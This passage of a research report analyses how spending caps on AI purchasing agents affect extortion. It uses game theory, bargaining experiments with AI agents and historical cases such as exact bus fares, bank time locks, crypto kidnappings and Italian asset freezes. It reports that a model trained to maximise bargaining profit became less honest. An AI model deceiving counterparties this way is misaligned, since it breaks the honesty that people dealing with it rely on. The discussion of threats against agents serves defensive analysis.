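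Katz's own exception may apply better to spending caps. Terms that a principal adopts only to manage an agent can commit that agent as a side effect. Firms cap their agents' spending to contain mistakes, and a seller who knows this will expect a cap even without seeing one. In the example, though, this would protect no firm unless nearly every firm had a cap.

A threatener can use a delegate too. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the theory to games in which both sides can sign hidden contracts. According to Koçkesen and Ok, many different outcomes are then possible, some favouring each side, so the theory no longer predicts who gives way.

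### What different proofs establish

The firm could try to prove that its agent has a cap. One option is a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under fixed rules. Each form of proof leaves something open:

| Proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate, shown to the other side | The user authorised the agent to pay up to this amount until this date | Whether the agent has other mandates, and how much of a budget it has already spent |
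| Confirmation from the card issuer | The issuer will currently decline larger payments on this card | Other cards, and whether the firm will raise the cap tomorrow |
| Published company policy | What the firm says all its agents will do | Whether the firm will keep its word under pressure |
| Smart contract | How much money it holds and what releases it | Money held anywhere else |

The threatener also has to see the proof before making the threat. A mandate shown at checkout comes too late, but anyone can read a policy on the firm's website beforehand. Anyone can also inspect a smart contract's contents at any time, as *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) explains. None of these proofs would stop someone who sends the same demand to thousands of firms without checking for them.

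Payment systems tend to hide limits. AP2 keeps the cap out of the mandate that goes to the merchant and requires agents to reveal only the conditions needed to check a particular purchase. But the protocol allows a merchant to process its own payments, and such a merchant could still see the cap.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that agents could certify that they have "sufficient funds" without disclosing a balance. To deter extortion, an agent would have to prove the opposite, that its funds are insufficient, which is much harder. A firm can show that one account holds $500, but however many small accounts it shows, it could still have a large one.

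Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that it is easier to prove something true than something false, and that a reputable auditor can vouch for a person's income. An auditor could likewise confirm that the agent has no other cards. But the firm is able to pay $20,000, so no honest auditor could confirm that it isn't.

### What a visible limit gives away

A threatener who can see the cap knows how much to demand. If the firm hides a $500 cap, the seller may ask for $20,000 and get nothing, but if the cap is public, the seller can ask for $500, which the agent pays 30% of the time.

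Even so, the firm does slightly better in this example with a public cap. With the earlier figures, a demand the agent can't meet costs the firm $1,000 on average, while a $500 demand costs it $850 if payment prevents the leak. A public cap also makes the threat worth much less to the seller.

The greater cost of publishing the cap is likely to come from ordinary purchases. A supplier that would have charged $350 for software might ask for $480 once it sees a $500 cap. If publishing the cap raised the average price by $10, a firm making 200 purchases a year would pay an extra $2,000. The public cap would have to prevent two $1,000 threats a year to offset that.

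Hiding the number doesn't fully protect the firm from this. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI agent shop for headphones in 720 simulated conversations. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. The estimate rose by 21 cents for each extra dollar in the budget when the agent had a secret budget. When the agent instead had only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights, the estimate rose by a dollar for each extra dollar the description implied. Removing personal details from the conversations barely helped, because the way the agent shopped still revealed how much the customer would pay.

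A firm that hides its cap can therefore end up with the disadvantages of both secrecy and disclosure, because suppliers learn roughly what it will pay while a threatener still has no proof that the agent can't pay more. Sellers are also likely to get better at estimating hidden caps. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained an AI seller against three buyers with hidden budgets. Every buyer was made to open with a similarly low offer, so the seller had to find out more through conversation.

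Knowing a limit doesn't always help an AI bargainer. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the side that knew both limits got the worse deal with all five models, contrary to theory. The uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the gains. It often opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit, while the informed side made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. The models had not been trained to bargain, and neither side made threats. When the researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest, so a firm shouldn't expect sellers' agents to keep making such moderate offers and concessions.

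As a compromise, the firm could prove only that the cap is below some amount. With the earlier figures, a seller who knows the cap is under $150 expects to lose at least $2 by threatening the agent. The firm could therefore certify that the cap is under $150 without telling its suppliers the exact figure, which might be $90.

### Why the principal may lift the limit

Suppose the firm has proved to the seller that its agent has a $100 cap. The seller writes to the finance director and asks for $900 to keep the records private. Refusing would cost the firm $1,000 on average, so a director who compares the two figures and trusts the seller to keep its promise will raise the cap and pay. The cap won't deter a seller who foresees this.

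Economists call this kind of change *renegotiation*. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if a principal and a delegate know the same things and can change their contract at any time for free, delegation gives no commitment, even if the opponent has seen the contract. The problem is probably worse with an AI purchasing agent because it has no fee to lose. A human delegate who earns a fee for rejecting low offers will want compensation before giving up that fee.

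The result changes if renegotiation is costly. In the ultimatum game, a responder whose tough delegate is about to reject a low offer could gain $1 by writing a new contract. If the new contract costs $1 or more, the responder has no reason to write it. The proposer knows this and makes the high offer. The responder still benefits only if hiring the delegate costs less than the $4 gained by doing so.

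We can write a similar condition for extortion. Let H be the harm from the leak, x the chance that the seller carries out a refused threat, and R the cost of lifting the limit. The director pays a demand D only if D + R is less than x × H, so the most the seller can collect is just under

**x × H − R**

The seller can collect almost $1,000 if lifting the limit is free, but only almost $700 if lifting it costs $300 in staff time and legal fees. Approaching the director costs the seller $150, so even a limit the director can lift makes the threat unprofitable if R, the cost of lifting it, is at least $850. A director who weighs these costs would refuse a demand for $20,000, so the danger comes from a seller who asks for less.

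*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) bases a theory of bargaining on what bargainers lose by conceding. It supports the view that a limit can have some force even if someone could lift it, though it concerns ordinary bargaining, not extortion.

Delay, like cost, can make a limit hold if the principal needs longer to lift it than the threatener can wait, or if the harm will have happened before the principal can lift it.

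### Five ways to control an override

If the director can change the cap in an app, R is close to zero. The cap then stops only a threatener who can't contact the director.

A compulsory waiting period, such as the one Brazil imposes on requests for higher transfer limits, is harder to get around. Schelling's closest example is a US government team negotiating under a law when Congress can't meet in time to change it. The wait helps only if the firm can't waive it and has no other account to pay from.

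Requiring a second signatory helps protect the firm against a director who panics or is dishonest, but does less to stop a payment that is cheaper than refusing. If both signatories work for the firm, they face the same choice between paying $900 and losing $1,000 on average, so they will probably make the same decision.

An outside trustee has less reason to agree to raise the cap, as does an approver who wouldn't be blamed for the leak. But if the firm only owes the trustee a penalty for raising it, the trustee might waive the penalty for a small sum, like the third party in the house buyer's bet. Schelling calls such a penalty a "transfer cost" and contrasts it with a "real cost", such as the expense of travelling to find the third party. A real cost is a stronger commitment because the parties can't agree to waive it.

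A trustee can also have its own reasons never to give way. Schelling imagines institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating, so nobody can tempt them to do it in a single case. A company that controlled spending limits for thousands of firms would be in this position, since it could lose many customers if it made one exception.

The firm and the trustee can't rely on a contract that forbids changes, because courts generally refuse to enforce such terms (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, *Mediated Renegotiation*, 2025). In a 1919 New York case, Justice Cardozo wrote, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

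Attar and colleagues propose a way to discourage renegotiation without forbidding it. They consider an employer who wants to change a worker's contract after the worker has chosen how hard to work. The worker privately reports the employer's new offer to an automated mechanism before deciding whether to accept. The mechanism then randomly improves or worsens the worker's existing terms, and only the worker learns which. The worker accepts the new offer only if the existing terms got worse, which makes new offers too expensive to be worthwhile for the employer. A smart contract could run the mechanism without a trusted third party. The mechanism needs two parties with separate interests, so it might suit a firm and its trustee but not a firm and its own software.

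The strictest option is code that nobody can change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that holds money in escrow and releases it only when the agent proves it has met the agreed goal. If the deadline comes first, the system refunds the money. Neither step needs anyone's approval, so a threat against the director can't release the money early, and the rules hold even if someone has hijacked the agent. But the director could still pay from another account, or wait for the refund and pay with that.

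Rigid limits also have a downside when there is no threat. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, model a seller, such as a car dealer, who gives a salesman a publicly known minimum price. In one numerical example, the policy raises the seller's expected profit by more than 65%, but 39% of possible sales fall through. A firm with an unchangeable cap would similarly miss some purchases it wanted to make.

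Threateners can use smart contracts too. *Game theory on the blockchain* shows that when both sides can use them, one side can commit to a rule for responding to whatever the other does, and a threat is such a rule. A threatener could write a program that publishes the records unless payment arrives by midnight, and then have no way to stop it.

Schelling considered a world in which anyone could make a completely binding promise, and concluded that whoever commits first wins. If the parties communicate by letter, however, each may commit before hearing from the other, and then neither can give way. If the firm can't change its cap and the threatener can't stop the threat, the firm suffers the leak and the threatener gets nothing. A firm that chooses such a cap should therefore publish it as early as possible. It also needs to trust the technology behind the cap, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized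 Commitment Devices* lists weaknesses in existing commitment systems, including poor privacy and users who manipulate them.

### Whether a revocable limit is a commitment

The case against revocable limits follows from Koçkesen and Ok's result. If the director can lift the cap for free and would rather pay than risk a leak, the cap changes only which person the seller has to persuade. On this view, publishing the cap does nothing against extortion and may raise the price of ordinary purchases.

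The opposing view is that, in practice, lifting a limit always takes at least a little effort and threateners can't always reach the principal. A stranger who sends automated demands to shopping agents may not know whom the agents work for. If finding the principal would cost $1,000, a possible payment of $900 isn't worth pursuing, even if the principal could raise the cap in seconds.

A revocable limit can also have some force when the parties know different things. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) shows that renegotiable contracts can still work as commitments when the parties have different information. An agent that doesn't pass on threats creates such a difference, because a director who hasn't heard of a threat has no reason to raise the cap. The seller can remove the difference by writing to the director.

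A firm might also refuse to lift its cap to discourage later threats. Cai and Cont note that a seller who uses many delegates, or one delegate for many sales, can credibly refuse to renegotiate because its reputation is at stake. A firm with 200 agents has a similar reason to refuse. But Schelling points out that a reputation can bind someone only if others can see both the original position and the outcome. Extortion payments are usually secret, and a threatener can offer to keep them secret.

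The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether the threatener can easily reach the principal and whether the threat will last until the principal can pay. If both are true, the limit holds only if the principal would still refuse after comparing the demand with the harm. The seller with the order records knows the firm, can write to the director and can wait, so an app setting gives the firm almost no protection against that seller. The same setting could deter a stranger who knows about the cap but has only the agent's address. These conclusions rest on theory, because none of the experiments with AI bargainers described here let a principal lift a limit in response to a threat.

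## Whether threats move to the person who holds the money

If a purchasing agent can pay no more than $100, a seller who threatens it can threaten the finance director instead, look for another firm whose agent has no cap, or give up. *Displacement* is the movement of threats from a protected target to a less protected one, in this case to the agent's principal or to another agent. Nobody has measured either kind for AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns bus drivers, bank cashiers and owners of cryptocurrency, and much of it is about robbery rather than extortion.

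### Exact fares on buses

In the 1960s, American bus drivers carried cash to give change. Combined robberies and assaults of drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, as Gray reported in *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers* (1971). In May 1968, a robber in Washington, D.C., shot a driver, and eight days later someone murdered another driver. For two weeks, drivers refused to work night shifts.

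The city's transit commission considered protective shields but decided they would take too long to test, so it took away the drivers' change instead. George Mason University's *Crime on the Bus* reports that a passenger who offered a dollar for a 27-cent fare got a punched slip of paper and had to take it to a company office to collect the difference. The driver put the money into a locked box and had no key. The scheme started at night in June 1968 and ran at all hours by August. Passengers soon learned to bring the right fare, and the city had only two bus robberies between 11 June and 31 August.

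New York introduced exact fares on its buses in August 1969. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, a study for the New York City-Rand Institute, used the city's records to work out where the robbers went. Bus robberies had risen from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the change. Afterwards, no month had more than seven. The Stanford Research Institute found an average fall of 98% in 15 cities that made the same change, although it followed them for nine months at most.

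Annual growth in subway robberies, meanwhile, doubled from 46% to 92%. A transit policeman told a reporter that the men who used to hold up buses and taxis were now robbing the subway's change booths.

Chaiken and colleagues suggest that many of these men had previously robbed the subway. They fitted a trend line to subway robberies from before and after the wave of bus robberies and found growth of about 56% a year. Whenever there was more than one bus robbery every three days, subway robberies were below the trend, but the total for buses and subways was above it. It seems that some subway robbers switched to buses while robbing them was profitable, and that buses also attracted people who would not have robbed the subway. After exact fares came in, subway robberies returned to the trend.

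Exact fares therefore protected drivers almost completely, even while robbers were still active elsewhere in the city. Some robberies moved back to subway clerks and passengers. The rest disappeared from buses and subways but may have moved somewhere else. Taxi robberies rose just after the change, though Chaiken and colleagues call the evidence for a shift to taxis "marginal at best". They also had no good explanation for the steady growth in subway robberies. If that growth would have slowed without exact fares, more of the later subway robberies moved there from buses than their analysis implies.

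The study found displacement to other targets but not to the bus company. It covered only subways and taxis, so it can't rule out a few robberies of company offices. But robbers had little reason to try those, because a gun would frighten a subway clerk as much as a bus driver, and robbing a booth yielded about $150 on average. To get the company's money, they would have had to raid its premises, or hold a driver hostage and negotiate.

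A stranger who sends the same threat to thousands of shopping agents is in a similar position to the bus robber. In the earlier example, an agent with no cap was a far more profitable target than the finance director, so a stranger who meets a capped agent would do better to try another agent. The seller with the order records can't switch to another target, because the records are useless for threatening any other firm.

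Caps may therefore also push more threats towards the people behind the agents as they become common. A stranger who meets a capped agent can easily find an uncapped one while most agents have no cap, but has more reason to look for the people behind them once nearly all do. This is an inference from the bus case, where robbers still had subway booths to go to.

A firm can also displace threats within its own business. Chaiken and colleagues quote the observation that an administrator responsible for buses, taxis and subways together might never have agreed to exact fares on buses. A firm that caps 150 of its 200 agents could similarly shift threats to the other 50, and a report on only the capped agents would make the policy look better than it was.

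Early results can also mislead. When New York put extra police on the subway at night in 1965, serious crime fell during the day too, although daytime patrols had not changed. The effect lasted about eight months, apparently until robbers worked out when the police were there. Uncapped agents might be temporarily protected in the same way if threateners assume that every agent has a cap.

### Locks that shut out the banker

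As safes became better at resisting drills and explosives, bank burglars had more reason to threaten the people who could open them. By the 1870s, most burglars could no longer open a good safe before morning. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a lock collector's account, they turned to kidnapping someone who knew the combination. In 1876, for example, burglars seized a bank cashier at home in Northampton, Massachusetts.

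In December 1868, the American locksmith James Sargent patented a design that put two locks on one vault door. The Hagley Museum, which holds the patent model, quotes his explanation that burglars "sometimes force the single holder of the combination" to open the vault. If the bank gave each combination to a different person, both had to be present to open the door. This also stopped either of them from robbing the bank alone.

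The bank could instead set the locks so that either one would open the door, which was useful if the other broke, but it then lost the protection against kidnapping. Even when both locks had to be opened, burglars could still get in by seizing two people on the same night, though this was harder.

Sargent's time lock, which went on sale in 1874, removed burglars' reason to seize anyone overnight. A clock inside the safe kept the bolts shut until a set hour, even if someone entered the right combination. Burglars would gain nothing by seizing the bank's president instead of the cashier, because the president could not open the safe either.

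Bankers were slow to accept time locks, which existed as early as 1831. According to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, they were reluctant to buy a lock that "barred friend as well as foe". If the clock failed, a bank could not reach its own money when customers came for it. Manufacturers therefore built two clocks into each lock, in case one stopped. They also charged about $10 a year to inspect the lock and another $5 to insure the bank against the cost of being shut out. The lock cost about $400, which could be as much as the safe.

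According to Invention & Technology, a series of kidnappings of bank managers in the late 1860s changed bankers' minds about time locks. Sargent's company then sold thousands of them. But neither history counts attacks on bank staff before and after, so the evidence that time locks reduced them is weak. The sales show that bankers believed the locks worked, and the manufacturers had good reason to encourage that belief. The Northampton attack came two years after the lock went on sale, so the lock did not immediately end such attacks. The theoretical case for time locks is much stronger, at least against kidnappers who can't wait until the safe opens.

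A cap on an AI agent is more like a better safe than a time lock. It makes the agent a poor target, but the finance director can still lift the cap and could be threatened into doing so. The equivalent of a time lock would be a limit that the director could not lift before a set time, and the firm would probably hesitate to adopt one for the same reason the bankers did.

### Recent attacks on people who can release money

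Robbers still use bank employees in this way. In Memphis, a gang put tracking devices on employees' cars to find out where they lived, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Robbers Who Tracked and Kidnapped Bank Employees Sentenced in Federal Court*. In September 2018, they seized one employee as she came home, took her to the bank and stole about $73,400. They stole $110,435 and $425,000 in two more kidnappings, and in the last one they also took the employee's three-year-old child. Times News (2017) reported a separate series of crimes across several states, which included the kidnapping of three families with bank connections in Tennessee, and of a bank employee and his mother in Connecticut.

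The Memphis robbers needed only someone who could get them into the bank, and an employee with a second job was easier to seize than a bank president. If extortionists move from threatening an AI agent to threatening people, they may likewise go no higher than the first person with enough authority. At the firm in our example, that could be an administrator who can change the agent's settings but whom nobody thinks of as a financial decision-maker.

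Owners of cryptocurrency both hold the money and can send it away themselves. The most thorough study of attacks on them is *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024). The term comes from a cartoon in which someone gets a password by threatening its owner with a $5 wrench. The researchers found press reports of 105 such attacks between 2014 and 2023. The attackers got the cryptocurrency, or the means to access it, in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six was unclear.

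Ordekian and colleagues explain that forcing somebody to make a large bank payment is difficult, whereas cryptocurrency has no ceiling on a single transfer. If they are right, limits on bank payments have pushed some attackers towards people who hold cryptocurrency. Their explanation is informed by interviews with victims and experts, but they interviewed no attackers and did not measure whether attackers changed targets.

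In two of the cases, attackers forced the victim to start a transfer, but the company handling it held large payments for 24 hours, which gave the victim time to report the transfer and stop it. These are only two cases, but they show that a delay can work even after attackers have frightened someone into paying.

The attacks have become more frequent since that study. Fortune (2026) reports 72 documented attacks in 2025, up 75% from 2024. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that attackers took $58 million in 2025 and more than $30 million by mid-2026 (Moyo, 2026, *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers*).

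France has had a large share of these attacks. Its prosecutors have charged 88 people over 12 kidnappings and count more than 135 cases since 2023, according to The Local's *France charges 88 over crypto kidnappings* (2026). The interior minister reported 77 for the first half of 2026, including attempts (COIN360, 2026), while an intelligence official in the same ministry put the number of abductions in 2025 at only about thirty (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The totals depend on what each official counts, and many victims don't report what happened. Ordekian and colleagues' interviewees described 11 attacks, only two of which had been reported to the police.

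Better digital security may have had some of the same effect as better safes did in Northampton. Ordekian and colleagues think that stronger defences against hacking led some criminals to use force. But their data also show attacks peaking in 2018 and 2021, when Bitcoin's price was high. More money in private hands would attract attackers even if nobody had improved any defences.

Individual cases show more about how attackers reach the person they want. In Minnesota in September 2025, two brothers held a family at gunpoint for nine hours and made the father transfer $8 million. Part of the money was on a device in a cabin three hours away. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brothers Charged in $8 Million Armed Crypto-Kidnapping Heist*, one brother drove him there while the other guarded his wife and son. Both men later pleaded guilty, as FOX 9 reported in *Texas brothers plead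 guilty in $8M cryptocurrency kidnapping in MN*. Keeping the device far away delayed the attackers by several hours, but they could wait because they had hostages.

Attackers can also reach a principal through someone else. When kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency company Ledger, they demanded the ransom from another co-founder (ASIS International, *Cryptocurrency Investors Up Security*). *Réponses face aux chantages liés aux cryptomonnaies*, a written question from Lechanteux to the French government, describes an attempt to kidnap a schoolboy in Toulon and demand a ransom from his older brother, who was known for his cryptocurrency business and lived in Dubai. Living abroad protected the brother from kidnapping, but attackers could still target his family in France.

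Attackers are sometimes wrong about who has the money. Fortune describes three men who tortured a 74-year-old man for 16 hours to get $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from his son, and gave up when they discovered that the son did not trade it. The son's inability to pay ended the attack but could not prevent it, because the attackers did not know beforehand that he couldn't pay.

Dividing control among several people is a common recommendation. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) advises organisations to split their cryptographic keys between people and places, a digital version of Sargent's two-lock door. Ordekian and colleagues add that a wallet needing several signatures lets a victim credibly say they can't make the transfer alone. A hostage-taker could still order the victim to phone the other signatories, so such a wallet works best if the signatories have agreed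 beforehand not to sign under threat.

### What makes a threat move up

The robbers on New York's buses left the bus company alone, while those facing strong safes went to the cashier's house. They acted differently because they stood to gain or lose different amounts by targeting whoever held the money. The same reasoning applies to the finance director. In the earlier example, a $20,000 demand had a 2% chance of success and was worth about $240 to the attacker. The table starts from that example and changes one figure at a time. All the figures are invented.

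| Change to the example | Value of threatening the director |
|---|---|
| No change | $240 |
| Finding and contacting the director costs $500 instead of $150 | −$110 |
| The principal can pay only $5,000 | −$60 |
| The harm matters less to the director, so the chance of payment is 0.5% | −$60 |
| The approach adds a 1% chance of an arrest that would cost the threatener $50,000 | −$260 |

Any one of these changes would stop a threatener who acts on the average result, but they don't apply equally to AI agents.

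**Finding the principal.** The Memphis robbers had to follow people home, but people who attack cryptocurrency owners often start with a name. At least 27 of the 105 victims in the press reports that Ordekian and colleagues studied were cryptocurrency professionals or public figures in the field. Companies that trade cryptocurrency have to collect customers' identity documents and addresses, and one interviewee compared these records to a shopping list for criminals.

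A firm's purchasing agent usually has to give a supplier the firm's name and a delivery address, so the supplier knows where to write. If someone stole a large collection of signed mandates along with customer records, the thief would also learn which people can authorise payments. An agent that buys through an intermediary, under the intermediary's name and address, would reveal less. But AI makes it cheaper to search for people. If finding and contacting the director cost $5 instead of $150, the threat would be worth $385.

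Whether a threat moves to the principal depends partly on how much more money the principal has than the agent can spend. With a 2% chance of payment, the threatener must demand about $8,000 to break even. A student who has $2,000 in savings and a shopping agent with a $100 cap is therefore a poor target, even if the threatener knows who the student is. The firm in our example is worth approaching because it has far more than its agent can spend.

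The threatener's beliefs about the principal's wealth matter as much as the wealth itself. Some of Ordekian and colleagues' interviewees thought they were safe because they owned little cryptocurrency. The researchers disagree, since attackers tend to assume that anyone in the business owns a lot. A small company with an impressive website could also be mistaken for a rich one.

The greatest difference between an AI agent and a bus driver is probably who suffers the harm. The robber threatened to shoot the driver, and the driver gave up the company's money to stay alive. Once the driver had no money, the robber could get the company's money only if the company would pay to protect its driver.

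Because an AI agent has no family to threaten, the threats that matter to it are mostly threats to its principal, such as leaking the firm's records or cancelling its deliveries. The seller can therefore send the same threat to the finance director, who already has a reason to want the harm stopped. This makes upward displacement more likely for AI agents than it was for bus drivers.

Some threats stay with the agent. Someone might threaten to waste the agent's time with endless offers, or to get its account banned from a marketplace. If the firm can start another agent in a minute with a new account, the director has almost nothing to lose by refusing. The firm can extend this protection by keeping its agents easy to replace and not letting any one of them hold records whose loss would harm the firm.

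When criminals targeted a cashier instead of a safe, a burglary became a kidnapping, which courts punish severely. A judge sentenced one of the Memphis robbers to 45 years. The man convicted over the kidnappings in Tennessee and Connecticut got four life terms plus 155 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Michael Anthony Benanti Sentenced to Serve Four Consecutive Life Sentences* (2017). One of twelve men sentenced for a series of home invasions to steal cryptocurrency got 47 years, according to the Department's *Twelve Defendants Sentenced for Violent Home Invasion Robberies to Steal Cryptocurrency*. These cases cover only people the police caught, so they can't show how many others the added risk of arrest discouraged.

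Organisers can also leave the risk to others. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that French police suspect three prisoners of using social media to run a kidnapping network from their cells. More than ten of the 88 people charged by French prosecutors were minors. Investigations can also take a long time. In January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reported the detention of seven suspects only in November.

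Someone who threatens an AI agent online may need only a second email to threaten the person who holds the money. That adds far less risk than a kidnapping, although a director is more likely than a purchasing agent to call the police. The risk is greatest for a supplier who makes threats, because the supplier's name and address are on the firm's invoices. The firm can raise that risk by promptly reporting threats from suppliers, but an anonymous stranger has less to fear from the police.

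## What happened when payers' own funds were frozen or capped

An extortionist who turns from the purchasing agent to the finance director can profit only if the director can access the firm's money, so the firm could restrict the director too. Italy applied a similar restriction when it froze the assets of kidnap victims' families, and Brazil capped the amount people could send by phone at night. Both policies addressed violent crime and didn't involve AI, but they show what can happen when a limit covers the person who would pay.

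### How Italy froze families' money

An *asset freeze* is an order barring a victim's family or firm from using its own funds to pay a ransom. Italian magistrates ordered freezes before any law provided for them. Some relied on their general duty to stop crimes from having further consequences, according to the senator Fumagalli Carulli (1996) in *Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione*. Whether a family could use its money therefore depended on who handled the case.

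The freeze became mandatory under a decree of January 1991, which parliament made permanent that March (Corte Suprema di Cassazione, *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8*, 1991). In any kidnapping for ransom, the prosecutor must request a freeze and the judge must order it. The freeze covers the assets of the victim, the victim's spouse, and any relatives or in-laws who live with them. The judge may also freeze other people's assets if there is good reason to think those assets will go towards the ransom. Each freeze lasts up to a year, and the judge can renew it.

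The law also tries to block ways around a freeze. Anyone who helps get a ransom to the kidnappers commits a crime, and so does anyone who knows about a kidnapping and fails to report it. Contracts made to raise the ransom are void. Italians who insure against ransom payments in Italy, even with a foreign company, face one to three years in prison.

But the law does not punish people who pay or stay silent to save a close relative. A judge can also release frozen money for the family's personal or business needs, or for a ransom payment that the authorities control to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers.

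According to Fumagalli Carulli, the aim was to make the exchange impossible by removing the money. This is the same idea as deleting the bottom row in Harrenstein and colleagues' game, except that the state does so for the family.

### How much of the decline the law explains

Kidnapping did become rare in Italy. Mazzenzana (2017), in *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*, reprints parts of a 1998 report by the Italian parliament's Antimafia Commission. Interior Ministry records in the report list 672 kidnappings for ransom between January 1969 and February 1998, with 694 victims. The worst year was 1977, with 75 victims. The yearly figures give these averages:

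| Period | Victims per year |
|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 49 |
| 1985–1990 | 12 |
| 1991, when the law took effect | 12 |
| 1992–1997 | 5 |

Most of the fall in kidnappings came before the law. The average number of victims a year dropped by 37 in the 1980s and by another seven after 1991. The later drop was still about 60%, so the law could have had a substantial effect on the kidnappings that remained. Magistrates' discretionary freezes may also explain some of the earlier fall, but the commission's figures don't show how many there were.

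Other things changed in 1991 too. A prosecutor, Roberto Pennisi, told the commission that the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, gave up kidnapping that year because it had taken control of the international cocaine trade. A month of cocaine trafficking brought in far more than kidnapping did, and attracted less attention. The 'Ndrangheta's clans also made peace in 1991 after a six-year war, and their new joint leadership wanted to operate quietly. The commission thought the freeze might have contributed to the end of the 'Ndrangheta's kidnappings, but did not try to separate its effect from these other causes.

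Wright, however, who has written about ransom bargaining from first-hand experience, attributes a significant reduction in Italian kidnapping to policy reforms (cited in Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012, *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*).

Barbieri and Mete (2021) disagree in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, calling the freeze a "weak explanatory factor" because kidnappings were already declining and did not stop in 1991. Their database covers 654 kidnappings by all kinds of gang between 1972 and 2012, 448 of which they attribute to the 'Ndrangheta. In their account, television coverage of long kidnappings in the late 1980s made voters angry with the governing parties, which responded with armed operations and harsher prison terms. In January 1990, officers of the Carabinieri, a military police force, killed all four members of a gang near Luino before they could seize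 their victim.

The timing is strong evidence that the 1991 law did not cause most of the decline. The political explanation has weaker support because it relies heavily on one kidnapping and Barbieri and Mete did not test it statistically. Nobody has shown how many kidnappings there would have been after 1991 without the law.

### Payments the freeze did not stop

Six more people were kidnapped in Calabria in 1992 and 1993. According to the commission's report in Mazzenzana, the victims were not rich and the kidnappers did not belong to the 'Ndrangheta. Pennisi thought the kidnappers believed that somebody else would pay if the family couldn't. Newspapers had widely reported that parts of the Italian state had paid some earlier ransoms. The commission thought it reasonable to suppose that these kidnappings stopped once the kidnappers' belief proved wrong.

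If that is right, freezing a family's assets did little to deter kidnappers who expected another source of money. But the commission's explanation is only a hypothesis. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that official ransom payments, which leave few records, continued after 1991. They suggest that the Interior Ministry kept up its secret contacts with kidnappers until the 'Ndrangheta was already giving up kidnapping.

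Families probably went on paying too. The commission said that in those years nobody except the victims' relatives had paid ransoms, which implies that some relatives had. Wright reports that families who faced a freeze either didn't report the kidnapping or turned to friends for the money.

This makes the official figures harder to interpret, because the ministry's records would omit any kidnapping that nobody reported. Barbieri and Mete say that families reported almost all kidnappings, but they are describing the whole period. A family might be able to hide an absence of a day or two, though hardly one of several months, so the true decline after 1991 could be smaller than the recorded one.

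Fumagalli Carulli objected to the freeze partly because of this silence, since kidnappers often made mistakes while negotiating with families that helped the police catch them. The senator cited the case of eight-year-old Patrizia Tacchella. A group of small-business owners kidnapped her in January 1990, hoping to save their companies, and she was free by April. The bill would have made the freeze optional and kept it only for victims and for people who refused to tell the authorities what they knew.

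Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988 and first demanded eight billion lire, about €8 million in today's money. His family paid one billion that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and asked for two billion more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required it. The kidnappers kept holding Casella until he escaped in January 1990, after 743 days. The freeze came after they had taken him and learned that his family could raise a large sum.

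Kidnappers seized Giuseppe Soffiantini in June 1997, six years after the law, and demanded 20 billion lire. They sent letters through a priest and family friends, and asked one friend to deliver a letter without telling the police. They mutilated Soffiantini twice. In 1998, prosecutors asked a judge to release money for a controlled ransom payment. A kidnapper who knew of this exception could reasonably hope that enough cruelty would persuade the authorities to use it.

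### Whether the freeze made kidnappings shorter

In *Abrogazione dell'articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, another senator, Martelli (1997), proposed repealing the freeze, arguing that it had lengthened captivity and reduced hostages' chances of release. The bill gave no figures. According to Barbieri and Mete, kidnappings lasted 49 days on average in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. The main increase therefore came before the law, but these averages can't show how long the later kidnappings would have lasted without it.

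Detotto and colleagues studied this question in Sardinia, where kidnapping goes back more than five hundred years. In their model, the kidnapper decides each day whether to accept the family's current offer or wait for a better one. The offer grows as relatives sell property or become more desperate. But guarding a hostage costs money, and each day the hostage might escape or die, or the police might arrive.

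Suppose, with invented numbers, that the family can offer $100,000 immediately and $10,000 more each day. Holding the hostage costs $1,000 a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that the kidnapper loses everything. If we ignore the punishment, the kidnapper waits as long as

**0.99 × (current offer + 10,000) − 1,000 > current offer**

This holds until the offer reaches $890,000, after 79 days.

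A freeze could shorten or lengthen a kidnapping. If it slowed the growth of the family's offer to $2,000 a day, the kidnapper would do best to take the first offer of $100,000 at once. If it cut the first offer to $20,000 but left the growth unchanged, the kidnapping would last 87 days. Detotto and colleagues expected the law to shorten kidnappings, because a family can sometimes pay before the authorities act but finds it harder to raise money afterwards.

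They tested this on 134 kidnappings between 1960 and 2010, using a survival model, a method for studying how long things such as strikes or spells of unemployment last. The model estimates the *hazard*, which here is roughly the chance that a kidnapping still going on at the start of a given day ends that day:

**hazard = baseline hazard for that day × e^(xβ)**

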